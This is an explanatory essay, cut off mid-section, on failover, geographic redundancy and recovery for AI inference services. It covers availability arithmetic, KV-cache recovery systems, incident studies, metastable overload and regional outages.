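# Failover, geographic redundancy and recovery for AI services, and what they offer AI safety

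## What do failover, redundancy and recovery involve, and what do they assume?

Failover is the automatic transfer of work from a failed part of a computer system to a standby, which may be another machine, another data centre, a simpler program or a person. It depends on redundancy, which means keeping more parts than the system needs in normal operation. Both help with recovery, which means returning a service to a known good state after something goes wrong. Telephone networks, banks and web companies have used these methods for decades. Companies that offer AI models over the internet use them too, because their models run on servers, networks and databases that can fail.

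The model is an unusual part of an AI service because it can give a wrong or harmful answer while every server runs normally. Engineers developed failover for parts that break in more obvious ways. They use "fault" to mean a defect in a part, such as a bad memory chip or a mistyped setting, and say a "failure" occurs when the service does not do what it should. Redundancy is meant to keep faults from causing failures.

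### One failure, from detection to return

Suppose a chat service runs in two regions. A region is a cloud provider's cluster of data centres in one area, divided into several availability zones, each with its own power. The eastern region serves all the users, while the western region stands by with a copy of the software, the model and the stored conversations. A network fault then cuts the eastern servers off from their database.

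The trouble first shows up in a health check, in which a monitor sends each server a small request every few seconds. Under the rules in Cloudflare's *Monitors and health checks*, the server passes if it responds in time with the expected status code and, if the operator requires it, a particular piece of text. How much a pass proves depends on what the check covers. Amazon Web Services' *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing* distinguishes liveness checks, which show that the machine is up; local checks, which cover its own software and disks; and dependency checks, which cover the other systems it needs. In this example, the liveness check would pass all afternoon, and only a dependency check would catch the lost database.

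A person or an automated system must then decide whether the region has failed. A single missed reply isn't enough evidence, because networks drop messages and busy servers run late, so the operator sets a rule in advance, such as three misses in a row at ten-second intervals. Requiring more misses prevents needless failovers but makes users wait longer when the region really has failed. Many organisations also want a person to judge whether a whole region has been lost. In the disaster recovery plan that Microsoft recommends to its cloud customers, monitoring raises the alert, an incident manager rates its severity, and a senior operations lead declares the outage before anyone moves traffic. These steps take time. According to Google's *Introduction* to site reliability engineering, the company's method of running large services, a system that avoids emergencies needing human intervention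 will have higher availability than one that needs hands-on work, even if the first fails more often.

When a server dies, users keep sending messages. Each message that waits for the server ties up memory and connections in the software at the front of the service, and enough of them can bring that software down too. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes a way to prevent this, using a small program that sits between that software and the server and has three states. While the breaker is closed, it lets requests through and counts recent failures. If the count passes a threshold within a set period, the breaker opens and starts a timer. While it is open, every request immediately fails or gets a stored default reply. When the timer runs out, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a few trial requests through. It closes after a run of successes, but a single failure reopens it and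 restarts the timer. The breaker limits the trial requests because a server that has just recovered may handle only a small load, and a flood of waiting requests could make it fail again.

The operator now has to send users to the western region, and AWS's *Disaster recovery options in the cloud* describes two ways to do it. One is to change the service's entry in the domain name system, the internet's address directory. Some users' devices will keep trying the east for a while because old entries remain in caches. The other is to publish one fixed address for both regions and let the provider's network send traffic to whichever region passes its checks. The western database, which has been a read-only copy, must also start accepting new messages. This takes less than a minute with an Amazon database built for the purpose.

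Engineers can then repair the east without keeping users waiting. Google attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system, so the repair is often a rollback to the previous version. Google also reports that teams with a written playbook restore service about three times as fast as teams that improvise.

Returning traffic to the east, called failback, is difficult because the west now holds hours of conversations that the east lacks. Microsoft advises operators to automate failover but keep failback under deliberate control. Engineers confirm that the original region is healthy, reconcile the two sets of data, move the traffic back at a quiet hour, and test the service before closing the incident.

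### What a second region buys

Engineers judge all this work mainly by availability, the share of time for which a service is ready for use. AWS's *Understanding availability* gives the standard formula:

Availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

Mean time between failures (MTBF) here means the average time from the start of normal operation to the next failure, which other authors call mean time to failure (MTTF). Mean time to repair (MTTR) includes the time before anyone notices the failure, so slow detection lowers availability just as slow repair does.

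Suppose the eastern region fails ten times a year and each repair takes about 4 hours and 23 minutes. It is then down for about 44 of the year's 8,760 hours, so it is available 99.5% of the time. Now suppose the western region has the same record and the two fail independently. The chance that both are down at a given moment is 0.5% times 0.5%, or 0.0025%, which comes to about 13 minutes a year. AWS's *Availability with redundancy* extends this calculation to a third copy, which cuts the expected downtime to about four seconds a year. Further copies cost as much as the earlier ones but prevent almost no additional downtime.

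The product leaves out the time each transfer takes. If each of the ten failovers takes two minutes, users lose another 20 minutes a year, more than they lose to double failures. The product also leaves out anything the regions share. AWS's *Availability* explains that when a service cannot work without another system, their availabilities multiply, so a service at 99.99% that needs two others at 99.99% reaches only about 99.97%. If both regions of the chat service use one login system at 99.9%, that system alone takes the service down for almost nine hours a year, and having a second region does not reduce this downtime.

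Operators state their availability targets in "nines". According to AWS's table, 99.9% allows 8 hours and 45 minutes of interruption a year, 99.99% allows 52 minutes, and 99.999% allows five minutes. About the highest availability anyone has reached is 99.999%. Armando Fox, in *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)*, credits the US public telephone system with that level and adds that no system can match it if people must take part in every operational decision.

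Averages such as MTTR do not show how bad a single outage may be, so operators set two more limits that apply to each outage. AWS's *Disaster Recovery (DR) objectives* defines the recovery time objective as the longest acceptable delay between losing the service and restoring it, and the recovery point objective as the greatest acceptable age of the last recoverable copy of the data. If the chat service has a recovery time objective of five minutes and a recovery point objective of one second, an outage that starts at 3:00 must end by 3:05, and users may lose only what they typed in the last second before it.

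These objectives determine how much of the western region must be running before anything goes wrong.

| Arrangement | State of the second region beforehand | What failover requires | Recovery and cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cold standby | Backups exist, but nothing runs | Start servers, install software, restore data | Slowest and cheapest |
| Warm standby | A small working copy runs | Enlarge the copy to full size | Faster, at moderate cost |
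| Active-active | A full copy serves users all the time | Shift the failed region's share of traffic | Near-instant and most expensive |

AWS places a "pilot light" setup between cold and warm. Its data stays live, but its application servers are installed and switched off. Microsoft uses "hot standby" as another name for active-active, while AWS uses it for a full second environment that serves no users until the first one fails.

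The number of sites also affects cost. In an example from AWS, a service needs ten machines at its busiest. With two sites, it needs twenty machines, because each site must be able to carry the full load alone. With three sites, it needs fifteen, five at each, because any two sites can carry the full load if the third fails.

### Where the practices came from

Designers of early fault-tolerant computers used duplicate hardware to make them reliable. In triple modular redundancy, three units perform the same calculation and a voting circuit passes on the majority result. Fox (2002), in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing*, wrote that purpose-built systems such as the Space Shuttle's software had an excellent record but were very expensive to maintain and very difficult to change. Internet companies, by contrast, assembled services from ordinary parts and changed them constantly. Fox put the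 availability of their well-managed servers at 99% to 99.9%, lower than advertised.

Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley focused on reducing repair time. Brown and Patterson (2001), in *Embracing Failure*, argued that designers should put recovery first because hardware, software and people inevitably fail. Patterson and colleagues (2002), in *Recovery Oriented Computing*, called faults and operator errors "facts to be coped with, not problems to be solved", and presented data from internet sites in which operator error was the leading cause of outages. Halving the repair time raises availability exactly as much as doubling the time between failures, and repair time is easier to check. Fox pointed out that only the largest customers could test a claim that a disk lasts 120 years, whereas a recovery that takes hours can be timed directly.

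Fox also compared eBay's April 2002 outage, which lasted 280 minutes and affected most of its services, with a six-minute outage every week. The total downtime over a year would be about the same, but each short outage would affect far fewer users and probably make no news. The formula gives both cases the same availability, even though nearly everyone would prefer the short outages.

In *Crash-Only Software*, Candea and Fox (2003) argued that software that must survive crashes anyway needs no other way to stop. A component should be stopped only by crashing it and started only by running its recovery procedure. Recovery code then runs at every start, whereas ordinary systems use it only in rare emergencies and leave it poorly tested. In an informal comparison, a Windows XP machine took 48 seconds to restart after a crash and 61 seconds to shut down cleanly and restart. The off switch is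 outside the component, as when an operator cuts the power to a machine, so it works even if the component's own code has gone wrong. An early prototype that restarted single components completed 78% more user requests under injected faults than a version without such restarts. Candea and Fox limited the proposal to services whose work consists mostly of short tasks, and most requests had to be safe to repeat. An AI agent that spends hours on a job and sends emails along the way fits neither condition well.

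Google turned this work into a profession, site reliability engineering, which began in 2003 with a team of seven. Its leader was a software engineer who set out to design an operations group as a programmer would. The profession's best-known idea is the error budget, which is one minus the availability target. A service with a target of 99.99% may be down 0.01% of the time, and its developers may use that allowance to take risks in launching new features. Once they have used it up, managers may stop releases for the rest of the quarter. Google considers 100% the wrong target for almost everything, with pacemakers and anti-lock brakes among the exceptions. A reliable service can still be unsafe, and because the budget treats every lost minute alike, it suits outages better than harmful answers.

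### Fail-stop and Byzantine faults

Most failover, redundancy and recovery mechanisms work best when parts are fail-stop, meaning that each part delivers either correct results or nothing, so other parts can detect a failure. Real parts fail less cleanly, but a time-out can make many of them behave this way. If a server doesn't reply within the limit, the caller treats it as failed and a recovery program restarts it. Candea and Fox noted that this works for every kind of failure except Byzantine ones, and that their own design did not handle Byzantine failures or data errors.

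In a Byzantine fault, the faulty part keeps running and may do anything, including sending different information to different neighbours. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals around an enemy city try to agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors. The paper proves that, with oral messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreement only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total.

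If one of three generals may be a traitor, a bare majority of loyal generals is not enough to guarantee agreement. Suppose a commander sends orders to two lieutenants, who then compare notes. The first lieutenant has received "attack", but the second reports having received "retreat". Either the commander is a traitor who sent different orders, or the second lieutenant is a traitor who is misreporting his, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. He must obey a loyal commander, so he has to attack in both cases. But if the commander is the traitor, the second lieutenant reasons the same way and retreats, and the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) gives the general rule that tolerating n such faults takes 3n + 1 processors, or 2n + 1 if the messages carry digital signatures.

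A model that gives wrong answers resembles a component with a Byzantine fault, which keeps running but behaves incorrectly, more than one that has stopped. The classic remedy is to take a majority vote among several copies, but this works poorly for AI models. Voting works when working copies produce matching results and faulty copies are in the minority. Two working copies of a chat model may word the same answer differently, so a simple comparison would flag them as faulty. If the model itself has a defect, every copy has it, and the majority is wrong.

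### What a learned model is

People write the instructions in an ordinary program, and an engineer can usually trace a wrong result to the instruction that caused it. A learned model instead produces its output by combining the input with a very large set of numbers, called weights, in a fixed way. To set the weights, developers train the model by giving it an example, measuring how far its output is from the desired one, adjusting all the weights slightly to reduce the gap, and repeating this many times. A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of a text, and developers then train it further towards answers that people or other models rate highly. To answer a user, it calculates a probability for each possible next fragment, the surrounding software picks one, and the process repeats with that fragment added. Nobody wrote a rule for any particular answer, so there may be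 no single instruction to correct when an answer is bad.

No one has written down in full what counts as a good answer from an AI model. A program that sorts a list is correct if its output contains the same items and they are in order. Developers train a model largely because they cannot state such conditions for its task. Their examples and test questions specify the desired behaviour only for the cases they happened to sample, and their written guidelines have to be interpreted in each new case. Some tasks do have a complete test, such as writing a mathematical proof that a computer can check, but giving advice on a medical symptom does not. This undermines the usual measures of reliability. AWS counts a service as available when it "performs its agreed function successfully", but for open-ended conversation the parties have agreed on only part of the function. In *Reliability, Resilience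 and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024) apply failure rates and mean time between failures to AI. They define failure as any deviation from expected performance, but concede that what counts as an AI failure depends on the domain. Their worked example uses status data from platforms such as OpenAI's, which covers outages and degraded service but not fluent wrong answers.

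### The four assumptions behind the 13 minutes

The fall from 44 hours to 13 minutes depends on four assumptions: the service detects the failure, the spare fails independently, the spare can do the job, and there is a good earlier state to return to. Small departures from any of them make the actual downtime much longer than 13 minutes.

Failover depends on detection. If the monitor misses one of the ten eastern failures in a year, users lose service for at least 4 hours and 23 minutes, twenty times the predicted total, and for longer if the repair starts late because nobody knew. The share of failures that a system notices and acts on is called its detection coverage. Even ordinary services suffer gray failures, which users experience while the monitors report good health. The problem is worse with models. *Robust AI*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine learning systems, contrasts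 a crashed server with a forecasting model that raises no error but starts making wildly inaccurate predictions. A health check that looks for a prompt reply and a normal status code will pass that model every time.

The two chances can be multiplied only if the regions fail independently. One event a year that takes down both regions for the length of a normal repair causes the same 4 hours and 23 minutes of downtime, however reliable each region is on its own. Such common-cause failures can come from a shared login system, a faulty update sent everywhere at once, or a single supplier. Two regions that run the same model also share that model's flaws, no matter how far apart their data centres are.

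A standby needs enough capacity to take over the full workload. AWS warns customers to check that their quotas in the recovery region are high enough to scale up to full production there. The standby must also do the work well enough, which the formula doesn't measure, because it counts the service as up whenever the standby answers. An identical web server does the same work as the one it replaces, but a smaller language model, or one from another company, may respond just as promptly while handling hard questions worse or refusing different requests.

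An operator can return to a good state only if one exists and the operator can recognise it. Live copying between regions protects against the loss of a building, but it also copies damage. If a bug garbles conversations in the eastern region, the western region may have the garbled version within a second. AWS therefore tells customers to keep dated backups even when both regions are active. It adds that after corruption, the recovery point will always be some time before the discovery. The longer a defect goes unnoticed, the further back the operator must go to find a clean copy, and the more good work done since then is lost.

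## How does an AI service survive the loss of machines?

Large AI services lose machines routinely. *LUMEN* (Cao, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites records from large clusters that show several hardware incidents a day and, for jobs that serve a language model, a failure every few hours on average. Most of these failures are easy to notice because the machine stops responding, as when a chip overheats, a host crashes or a network link drops. A large model takes longer to restore than a web server does, and its spare machines cost more.

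### What a dead chip takes with it

Suppose a user of the chat service asks for a summary of a long contract. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes the route such a request takes through Microsoft's system. A gateway receives the request and sends it to a load balancer. The load balancer picks machines that pass their health checks and have room for more work, and groups the request with others into a batch. The batch goes to an inference engine, the program that holds the model's weights and calculates the answers. The engine runs on accelerators, which are chips that do a model's arithmetic quickly. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs).

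The engine first processes the whole contract at once, a step known as prefill, and then produces the summary one token (a fragment of text) at a time. For every token, each layer of the model computes a "key", which helps determine how relevant that token is to later ones, and a "value", the information it passes on to them. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the answer grows, so the engine keeps them in the chip's memory, in a store called the KV cache. Without it, the engine would process the contract again for every new token.

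Suppose a chip fails when the summary is half finished. The weights are safe because other copies exist on disk and on other machines. The contract and the words produced so far are also safe, provided the gateway has kept them. The KV cache is lost, and although another machine can recompute it from the text, this takes time, especially for long documents. *FailSafe* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the computation in the attention step, in which tokens draw on earlier ones, as proportional to N² + NL + N for N new tokens that follow L old ones. When a machine starts from nothing, L is zero and the N² term dominates, so a contract twice as long takes about four times as much computation in that step.

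The dead chip also stops the chips that work with it. The largest models do not fit in one GPU's memory, so engineers spread each copy over a group of chips. In tensor parallelism, the most common arrangement, every chip holds a slice of every layer, and the chips combine their results at each step. If one stops, the others can't finish a token. The group is available only when all its chips are, so a group of eight chips at 99.9% each is available 99.2% of the time. The largest sets of tightly linked GPUs now contain 72 chips, and a model that needed all of them would be available only 93% of the time.

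A machine failure also delays users whose requests were running on other machines. Cao and colleagues simulated a cluster of four workers, each a complete copy of a model, and stopped one of them. Until the cluster recovered, the average wait for the first token was 4.69 seconds instead of 1.16. Only 2.7% of the requests in that period had been running on the failed worker, and these waited about 26 seconds. The others waited about four seconds, mostly in queues, because three workers now carried the load of four. The slowdown was about as large in simulated clusters of up to 64 workers, but the researchers stopped a quarter of the workers in each cluster. One failure among 64 would add less than 2% to the load on each remaining worker.

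### Restoring an interrupted answer

The simplest way to recover is to restart the request from the user's prompt. This needs no preparation, but the user may see the answer begin again in different words. If the gateway has kept the partial answer, another worker can recompute the cache from the prompt and that partial answer, then continue from the next word. In both cases the user must wait for a new prefill.

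An operator can avoid most of that wait by keeping a second copy of the cache. The engine sends each new piece of the cache to another part of memory, or to another machine, while it works. A live cache can also be moved, but only while the old machine is still running, so this doesn't help when a chip fails without warning. *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier system, SpotServe, that moves caches during the roughly 30 seconds' notice a cloud provider gives before taking back a rented machine. According to *GhostServe* (2026), the cache can exceed 300 GB for very long inputs, and keeping full copies can use up a machine's memory and make the service less reliable.

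Three recent systems use such copies in different ways. FailSafe deals with the loss of one GPU in an eight-GPU machine. Standard engines run a model on one, two, four or eight GPUs, so after one failure they fall back to four and leave three healthy GPUs idle. FailSafe instead spreads the model over all seven remaining GPUs. It keeps a copy of the cache in the machine's ordinary memory, which survives a GPU fault, and each GPU loads only the pieces it lacks. With Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, FailSafe handled up to twice as much work as the four-GPU fallback. Another model in the tests, Mixtral 8x22B, needs at least five GPUs, so a standard engine cannot fall back to four, and one GPU failure idles the whole machine. FailSafe's copies would not help if the machine lost power.

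KevlarFlow handles the loss of a whole machine. It arranges each copy of the model as a chain of four machines, each holding a quarter of the layers. When one machine fails, the machine that holds the same quarter in another chain serves both chains until a replacement is ready. The machines also copy their caches to one another in the background, so interrupted answers can continue. This copying added 2.3% to the average response time in a cluster of eight machines and 4.0% in a cluster of sixteen. Qian and colleagues tested the design with a small model of 8 billion weights and one modest GPU per machine.

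In an older design, each worker sends all its cache copies to one fixed neighbour, which has to restore every interrupted conversation after a failure while serving its own users. LUMEN instead chooses a holder for each conversation separately. It adds each worker's current queueing delay to the time that worker would probably need to restore the copies it holds, and picks the worker with the lowest total. After a failure, the failed worker first loads a much smaller model, which drafts the next few tokens for the busiest of the other workers while the full model reloads. The full model on the busy worker checks the whole draft in one pass, keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, and replaces the rejected token with its own. Checking a draft is faster than writing one token at a time, and the method does not change the probabilities of the full model's answers.

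| System | Failure in the test | Recovery without the system | Recovery with it | What the time measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FailSafe (Xu and colleagues) | One of eight GPUs | 22 seconds | 0.12 seconds | Restoring weights and cache on the remaining GPUs |
| KevlarFlow (Qian and colleagues) | One or two machines out of 8 or 16 | Up to 10 minutes | 29 to 35 seconds | Getting the broken chain to serve requests again |
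| LUMEN (Cao and colleagues) | One of eight workers | 83.3 seconds with a restart, 82.8 with a fixed neighbour | 29.9 seconds | Waiting times returning almost to normal |

These times can't be used to rank the systems because they measure different things. FailSafe's 0.12 seconds covers only restoring data, and a separate throughput test in the paper allowed ten seconds for every change in the number of GPUs. KevlarFlow's ten-minute baseline comes from an earlier study, not from a measurement on the same machines. KevlarFlow also reports first-token waits up to 379 times shorter than those of a standard system. That figure comes from a level of traffic that overloaded the standard system but not KevlarFlow, so it mostly reflects the length of the standard system's request queue.

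LUMEN's benefit also depended on how busy the cluster was. At eight or nine requests a second, the average wait for the first token was less than 0.2 seconds different with LUMEN than with a plain restart. At twelve requests a second, the wait after a plain restart reached 26.7 seconds. An operator with plenty of idle capacity could do without most of these recovery mechanisms.

### Why idle capacity is hard to keep

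Few operators have much idle capacity. Almost any ordinary machine can replace a failed web server, and it needs little more than a program and some settings. But AI services usually need accelerators, which are scarce and expensive, and a spare one earns no money while it sits idle. Ranganathan and colleagues found that the supply of spare GPUs limited how quickly Microsoft could move work off faulty machines.

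A spare accelerator is also slow to start unless it already holds the model. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights is 140 GB. A machine that reads 2 GB a second from its local disk, the speed Cao and colleagues assumed in their simulations, needs 70 seconds to load it. If the operator has to start a new machine and fetch the weights over a network, recovery can take ten minutes, as in KevlarFlow's baseline. The spare must also be located where it has very fast links to the other chips in its group, because tensor parallelism depends on them.

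Operators therefore rely mainly on headroom, running every worker below its limit. If one of four workers fails, the load on each of the others rises by a third, so they can keep up only if each was less than 75% busy. Qian and colleagues cite studies in which GPUs ran at about 50% to 60% of capacity, which would leave enough headroom. But KevlarFlow uses this headroom for both redirected requests and cache copies, and it discards the copies when memory runs short. Requests are therefore least protected at the busiest hours, when a failure does the most damage.

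### What failed at Microsoft

Laboratory tests usually stop one machine cleanly. To see what goes wrong in practice, Ranganathan and colleagues studied all 156 incidents rated high-severity at Microsoft's AI inference service from April to June 2025. Engineers assigned each incident to one cause, and when they relabelled a sample, about 90% of the labels matched.

About 60% of the incidents began in the inference engine. Of those, 40% were time-outs, 29% were due to the engine running out of memory or another resource, and 12% were crashes. Infrastructure problems, such as bad machines and faulty deployment settings, caused 20% of all incidents. Model configuration caused another 16%, mostly through wrong or missing headers (the labels sent with a request), and operational problems, such as badly set alerts, caused 4%. Dead hardware was therefore a minor cause of high-severity incidents.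 Microsoft's redundancy may be part of the reason, because a hardware failure doesn't become a high-severity incident if a spare takes over.

Automated monitoring caught 74% of the incidents before customers reported them. Of all the incidents, 96% affected a single endpoint, the address at which customers reach one deployed model. Failover ended only seven incidents, in which engineers routed traffic elsewhere. They ended 14 by restarting machines and 15 by adding capacity. In 75 cases, nearly half, they only watched until the problem passed. Another 44, or 28%, needed a hotfix, an urgent change to code or settings. Hotfixes took the longest. In May, a quarter of the incidents took 49 hours or more to mitigate.

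The study covers only one company for three months. Microsoft rates severity from 0, the worst, to 4, and all 156 incidents were rated 2 or 2.5, so the set excludes any graver outage. An outage that took down many endpoints would be the most likely to get a graver rating, so the 96% may overstate how well Microsoft contains its failures. The 74% is a share of the incidents that somebody eventually noticed, so it doesn't measure detection coverage across all failures. Only about five incidents involved invalid output, mainly encoding errors. Fluent but wrong answers, which need other methods of detection, hardly appear.

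Bad answers appear much more often when users report the failures. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 705 failures that people had reported while running or adapting open models on their own machines. Crashes made up 61.1% and hangs 2.7%, but 33.9% were incorrect functionality, in which the program kept running and did the wrong thing. Many of these users were struggling with their own installations, so the shares don't carry over to a professional service. Still, the contrast with Microsoft's five incidents suggests that a provider's incident log is a poor source for finding bad answers.

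### Overload that outlasts its cause

Losing machines can start a failure that continues after they come back. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) described this pattern and gave it a common framework. A trigger, such as a burst of traffic or a loss of capacity, overloads the system, and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. The loop usually consists of retries, the repeat requests that software sends when it gets no answer.

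*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulated a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. If a client gets no reply within nine seconds, it sends the request again, up to three times. Arrivals rose to 20 a second for 200 seconds, then returned to 9.5. The server could handle that rate before the burst, but its queue was still full 600 seconds after the burst ended.

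With 100 requests in the queue, a new one waits about ten seconds, which is a second longer than its client will wait. The client gives up and sends another copy before the server answers, so the server spends its time on answers that nobody is waiting for. If every attempt fails, each request arrives four times, and the server receives 38 requests a second when it can handle only 10. Without retries, it would receive 9.5 a second and clear the backlog of 100 in about 200 seconds.

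Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports and found that metastable failures are rare but severe. The paper describes 22 cases at 11 organisations, and at least four of Amazon Web Services' 15 major outages in a decade were metastable failures. Outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and one lasted more than three days. Retries sustained over half of the cases. Operators often run systems in a state vulnerable to these failures because it is efficient. In the paper's example, a database can handle 300 requests a second, and adding a cache that answers 90% of requests lets the system serve 3,000. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle.

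The dated cases all come from 2021 or earlier, before chat models had a mass audience, but the same conditions exist in AI services. They run expensive hardware close to its limit, a failed worker's load moves to the others, and every retry of a long request requires another prefill. Microsoft's engineers saw a mild form of this wasted work when slow requests hit a time limit at the front of the service but the engine behind it still finished the answers. They began to stream answers piece by piece, which keeps the connection active. For one customer, the share of requests that timed out this way fell from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.47% in March.

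The best-known remedy for retries is backoff, in which a client waits longer before each new attempt and adds a random delay so that clients do not all return together. Brooker (2022) points out that backoff helps when a few clients send requests one after another, because each client sends less work while it waits. But a public service has a stream of new clients that send requests even while others are waiting, so backoff only delays the work. That is not enough in a long overload, when the service needs to receive less work overall.

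Retry budgets reduce the work directly. In the default mode that AWS's *Retry behavior* describes, each retry draws down a counter, and successful requests refill it. During an outage few requests succeed, so the counter runs out and the retries stop. In the simulated example, arrivals would then fall from as many as 38 a second to 9.5. The queue would shrink by one request every two seconds, and after about 20 seconds it would be short enough for answers to arrive in time again.

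Load shedding, in which the service refuses some requests so that it can answer the rest, was part of the recovery in over 55% of the cases that Huang and colleagues studied. When Alvaro and colleagues cut the arrivals in their simulation to eight a second, the queue soon drained. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends giving answers that take less work, such as by searching a smaller part of the index, before refusing anyone. If even those take too much work, the service can send the errors to a consistent subset of users so that the others keep good service. O'Reilly's *Handling Overload* warns that shedding gains little where refusing a request takes almost as much work as answering it, as with a simple lookup in memory. Shedding gains far more with language models, because a refusal at the gateway takes almost no computation and an answer can occupy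 accelerators for many seconds. Microsoft's load balancer does something similar when it caps the number of tokens waiting for an engine.

Standard reliability practice transfers best to easily detected failures like these. Ordinary monitors can detect a dead chip or a growing queue, another worker has the same weights, and the text of the conversation is enough to rebuild what the chip held. Recovery still depends on the failed part having worked correctly until it stopped. LUMEN labels each stored piece of the cache so that a new worker can find the right one, but it computes the label from the text, not from the cached numbers. If a faulty chip had miscalculated those numbers before it died, the label would still match, and the new worker would continue the answer from the damaged copy.

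## Do separate regions and providers fail separately?

A spare worker in the same building also fails when the building loses power, so large operators spread their machines over several sites. Distance protects a service against local events such as a fire, a flood or a missile strike, but not against the common-cause failures described earlier, such as a faulty update that reaches every site.

### What distance protects against

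AWS divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones. Chan (2026) reported in *Iran's revenge* that the zones of a region are all within 100 kilometres of one another and connected by fast network links. A fire or a local power cut will normally stop only one zone, but a war can affect all of them.

In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain. Water used to put out the fires caused some of the damage. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026) reproduces AWS's notice of 2 March, which listed two of the three Emirati zones as significantly impaired. The third zone was running, but some of its services were disrupted because they depended on the other two. Chan contrasted this local disruption with earlier AWS outages, which began in software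 and spread around the world.

AWS has separate regions in the UAE and Bahrain, but the same war hit both. A company that used Bahrain as the standby for its servers in the UAE could have had problems in both regions in the same week. AWS's only other region in the Middle East is in Israel, which Iran was also attacking. In April AWS lost a second zone in Bahrain, and the whole region became unavailable. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reported in September that AWS could not restore access to Bahrain or to one of its zones in the UAE. AWS said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

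Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that some customers permanently lost data. AWS had advised customers to move out of the Bahrain region after the first strike in March, and most did so before the second zone failed in April. Customers would have no such warning before an earthquake. An operator choosing a standby region therefore needs to consider which single events could affect both sites, and the distance between them is only a rough guide to that.

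### Capacity that is already running

A surviving region helps only if it can carry the extra load. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* describes a design in which a system keeps working when something it depends on breaks. For regions, static stability means that the survivors already have all the machines they need running. AWS's *Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior* says starting new machines after a failure is cheaper but rates static stability as the most reliable choice. Starting new machines works only if the system that starts them is healthy at that moment. Loading the weights also takes time, and other customers of the same cloud may be looking for accelerators too.

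The overhead depends on the number of regions. Suppose a service needs N machines at its busiest and has r regions. If one region fails, the other r − 1 must carry everything, so each needs N/(r − 1) machines. The total is rN/(r − 1), which exceeds N by a fraction of 1/(r − 1). For a service that needs 120 machines, this gives:

| Regions | Machines in each | Machines in total | Overhead | Highest safe load in normal operation |
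| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 120 | 240 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 60 | 180 | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 40 | 160 | 33% | 75% |

The same formula applies to zones. A customer who needs six machines and runs three in each of three zones, as in AWS's *Zonal services*, can lose one zone and still have enough. In the UAE two of three zones failed together, which would have left that customer with only three machines. Surviving any two losses takes an overhead of 2/(r − 2), or 200% with three sites and 100% with four. Few operators of AI services would pay that for idle accelerators. They can recover some of the cost by giving the spare machines work that can wait, such as overnight batch jobs, provided they can stop it at once when a region fails.

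### What a shared cause does to the sum

Static stability against one loss assumes that regions fail one at a time. The chat service described earlier had two regions, each down for 0.5% of the year, and their joint downtime came to 13 minutes a year if they failed independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of each region's downtime comes from causes that stop both regions together. Reliability engineers call this fraction the beta factor. The joint downtime then has two parts:

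- Shared causes: 0.05% of the year, or 4 hours and 23 minutes.
- Separate failures that happen to coincide: 0.45% × 0.45%, or about 0.002% of the year, which is 11 minutes.

The total is about 4.6 hours, roughly twenty times the independent figure. A third region would remove nearly all of the 11 minutes but would not reduce the 4 hours and 23 minutes of shared downtime. Halving that shared downtime would save more than two hours. Even with a beta factor of 0.01, the total would be 39 minutes, three times the independent figure.

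The figure of one tenth is only an illustration, and an operator would have to estimate the actual fraction from its own incident records. Published accounts of particular outages do show where shared downtime comes from.

### How one change reaches every region

OpenAI runs hundreds of clusters of machines around the world, managed with a program called Kubernetes. Each cluster has a data plane, which does the work for users, and a control plane, which administers the cluster. On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services failed or ran badly for more than four hours. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* traces the outage to a new telemetry service, which engineers had installed on every cluster to collect measurements and improve reliability. Its settings made every machine send demanding requests to the control plane, and each request took more work in a bigger cluster. In the largest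 clusters, thousands of machines did this at once, and the control planes failed.

The data plane can run largely without the control plane, but OpenAI's services found one another through an internal directory that depended on the control plane. Cached copies of old entries kept the services working for about 20 minutes, which hid the damage while the rollout continued. The engineers had tested the change a day earlier on a cluster too small to show the problem.

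Alerts fired at 3:13 pm and the engineers knew the cause by 3:16, but the rollout still reached the last clusters at 3:20. The engineers could not quickly remove the telemetry service because they needed access to the control planes, which the fault had overloaded. They shrank some clusters, blocked new requests to the control planes and added control-plane capacity, all in parallel. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38. Geographic spread was little help because every cluster received the change within 29 minutes. OpenAI promised to roll out such changes in stages and to build an emergency route into the control planes.

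Amazon's outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 started in one region, Northern Virginia (us-east-1). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how redundant parts can cause a failure by interfering with one another. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, a database. A program called the Planner regularly lists the servers that should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, each in its own zone, use the list to keep DynamoDB's entry in the domain name system up to date.

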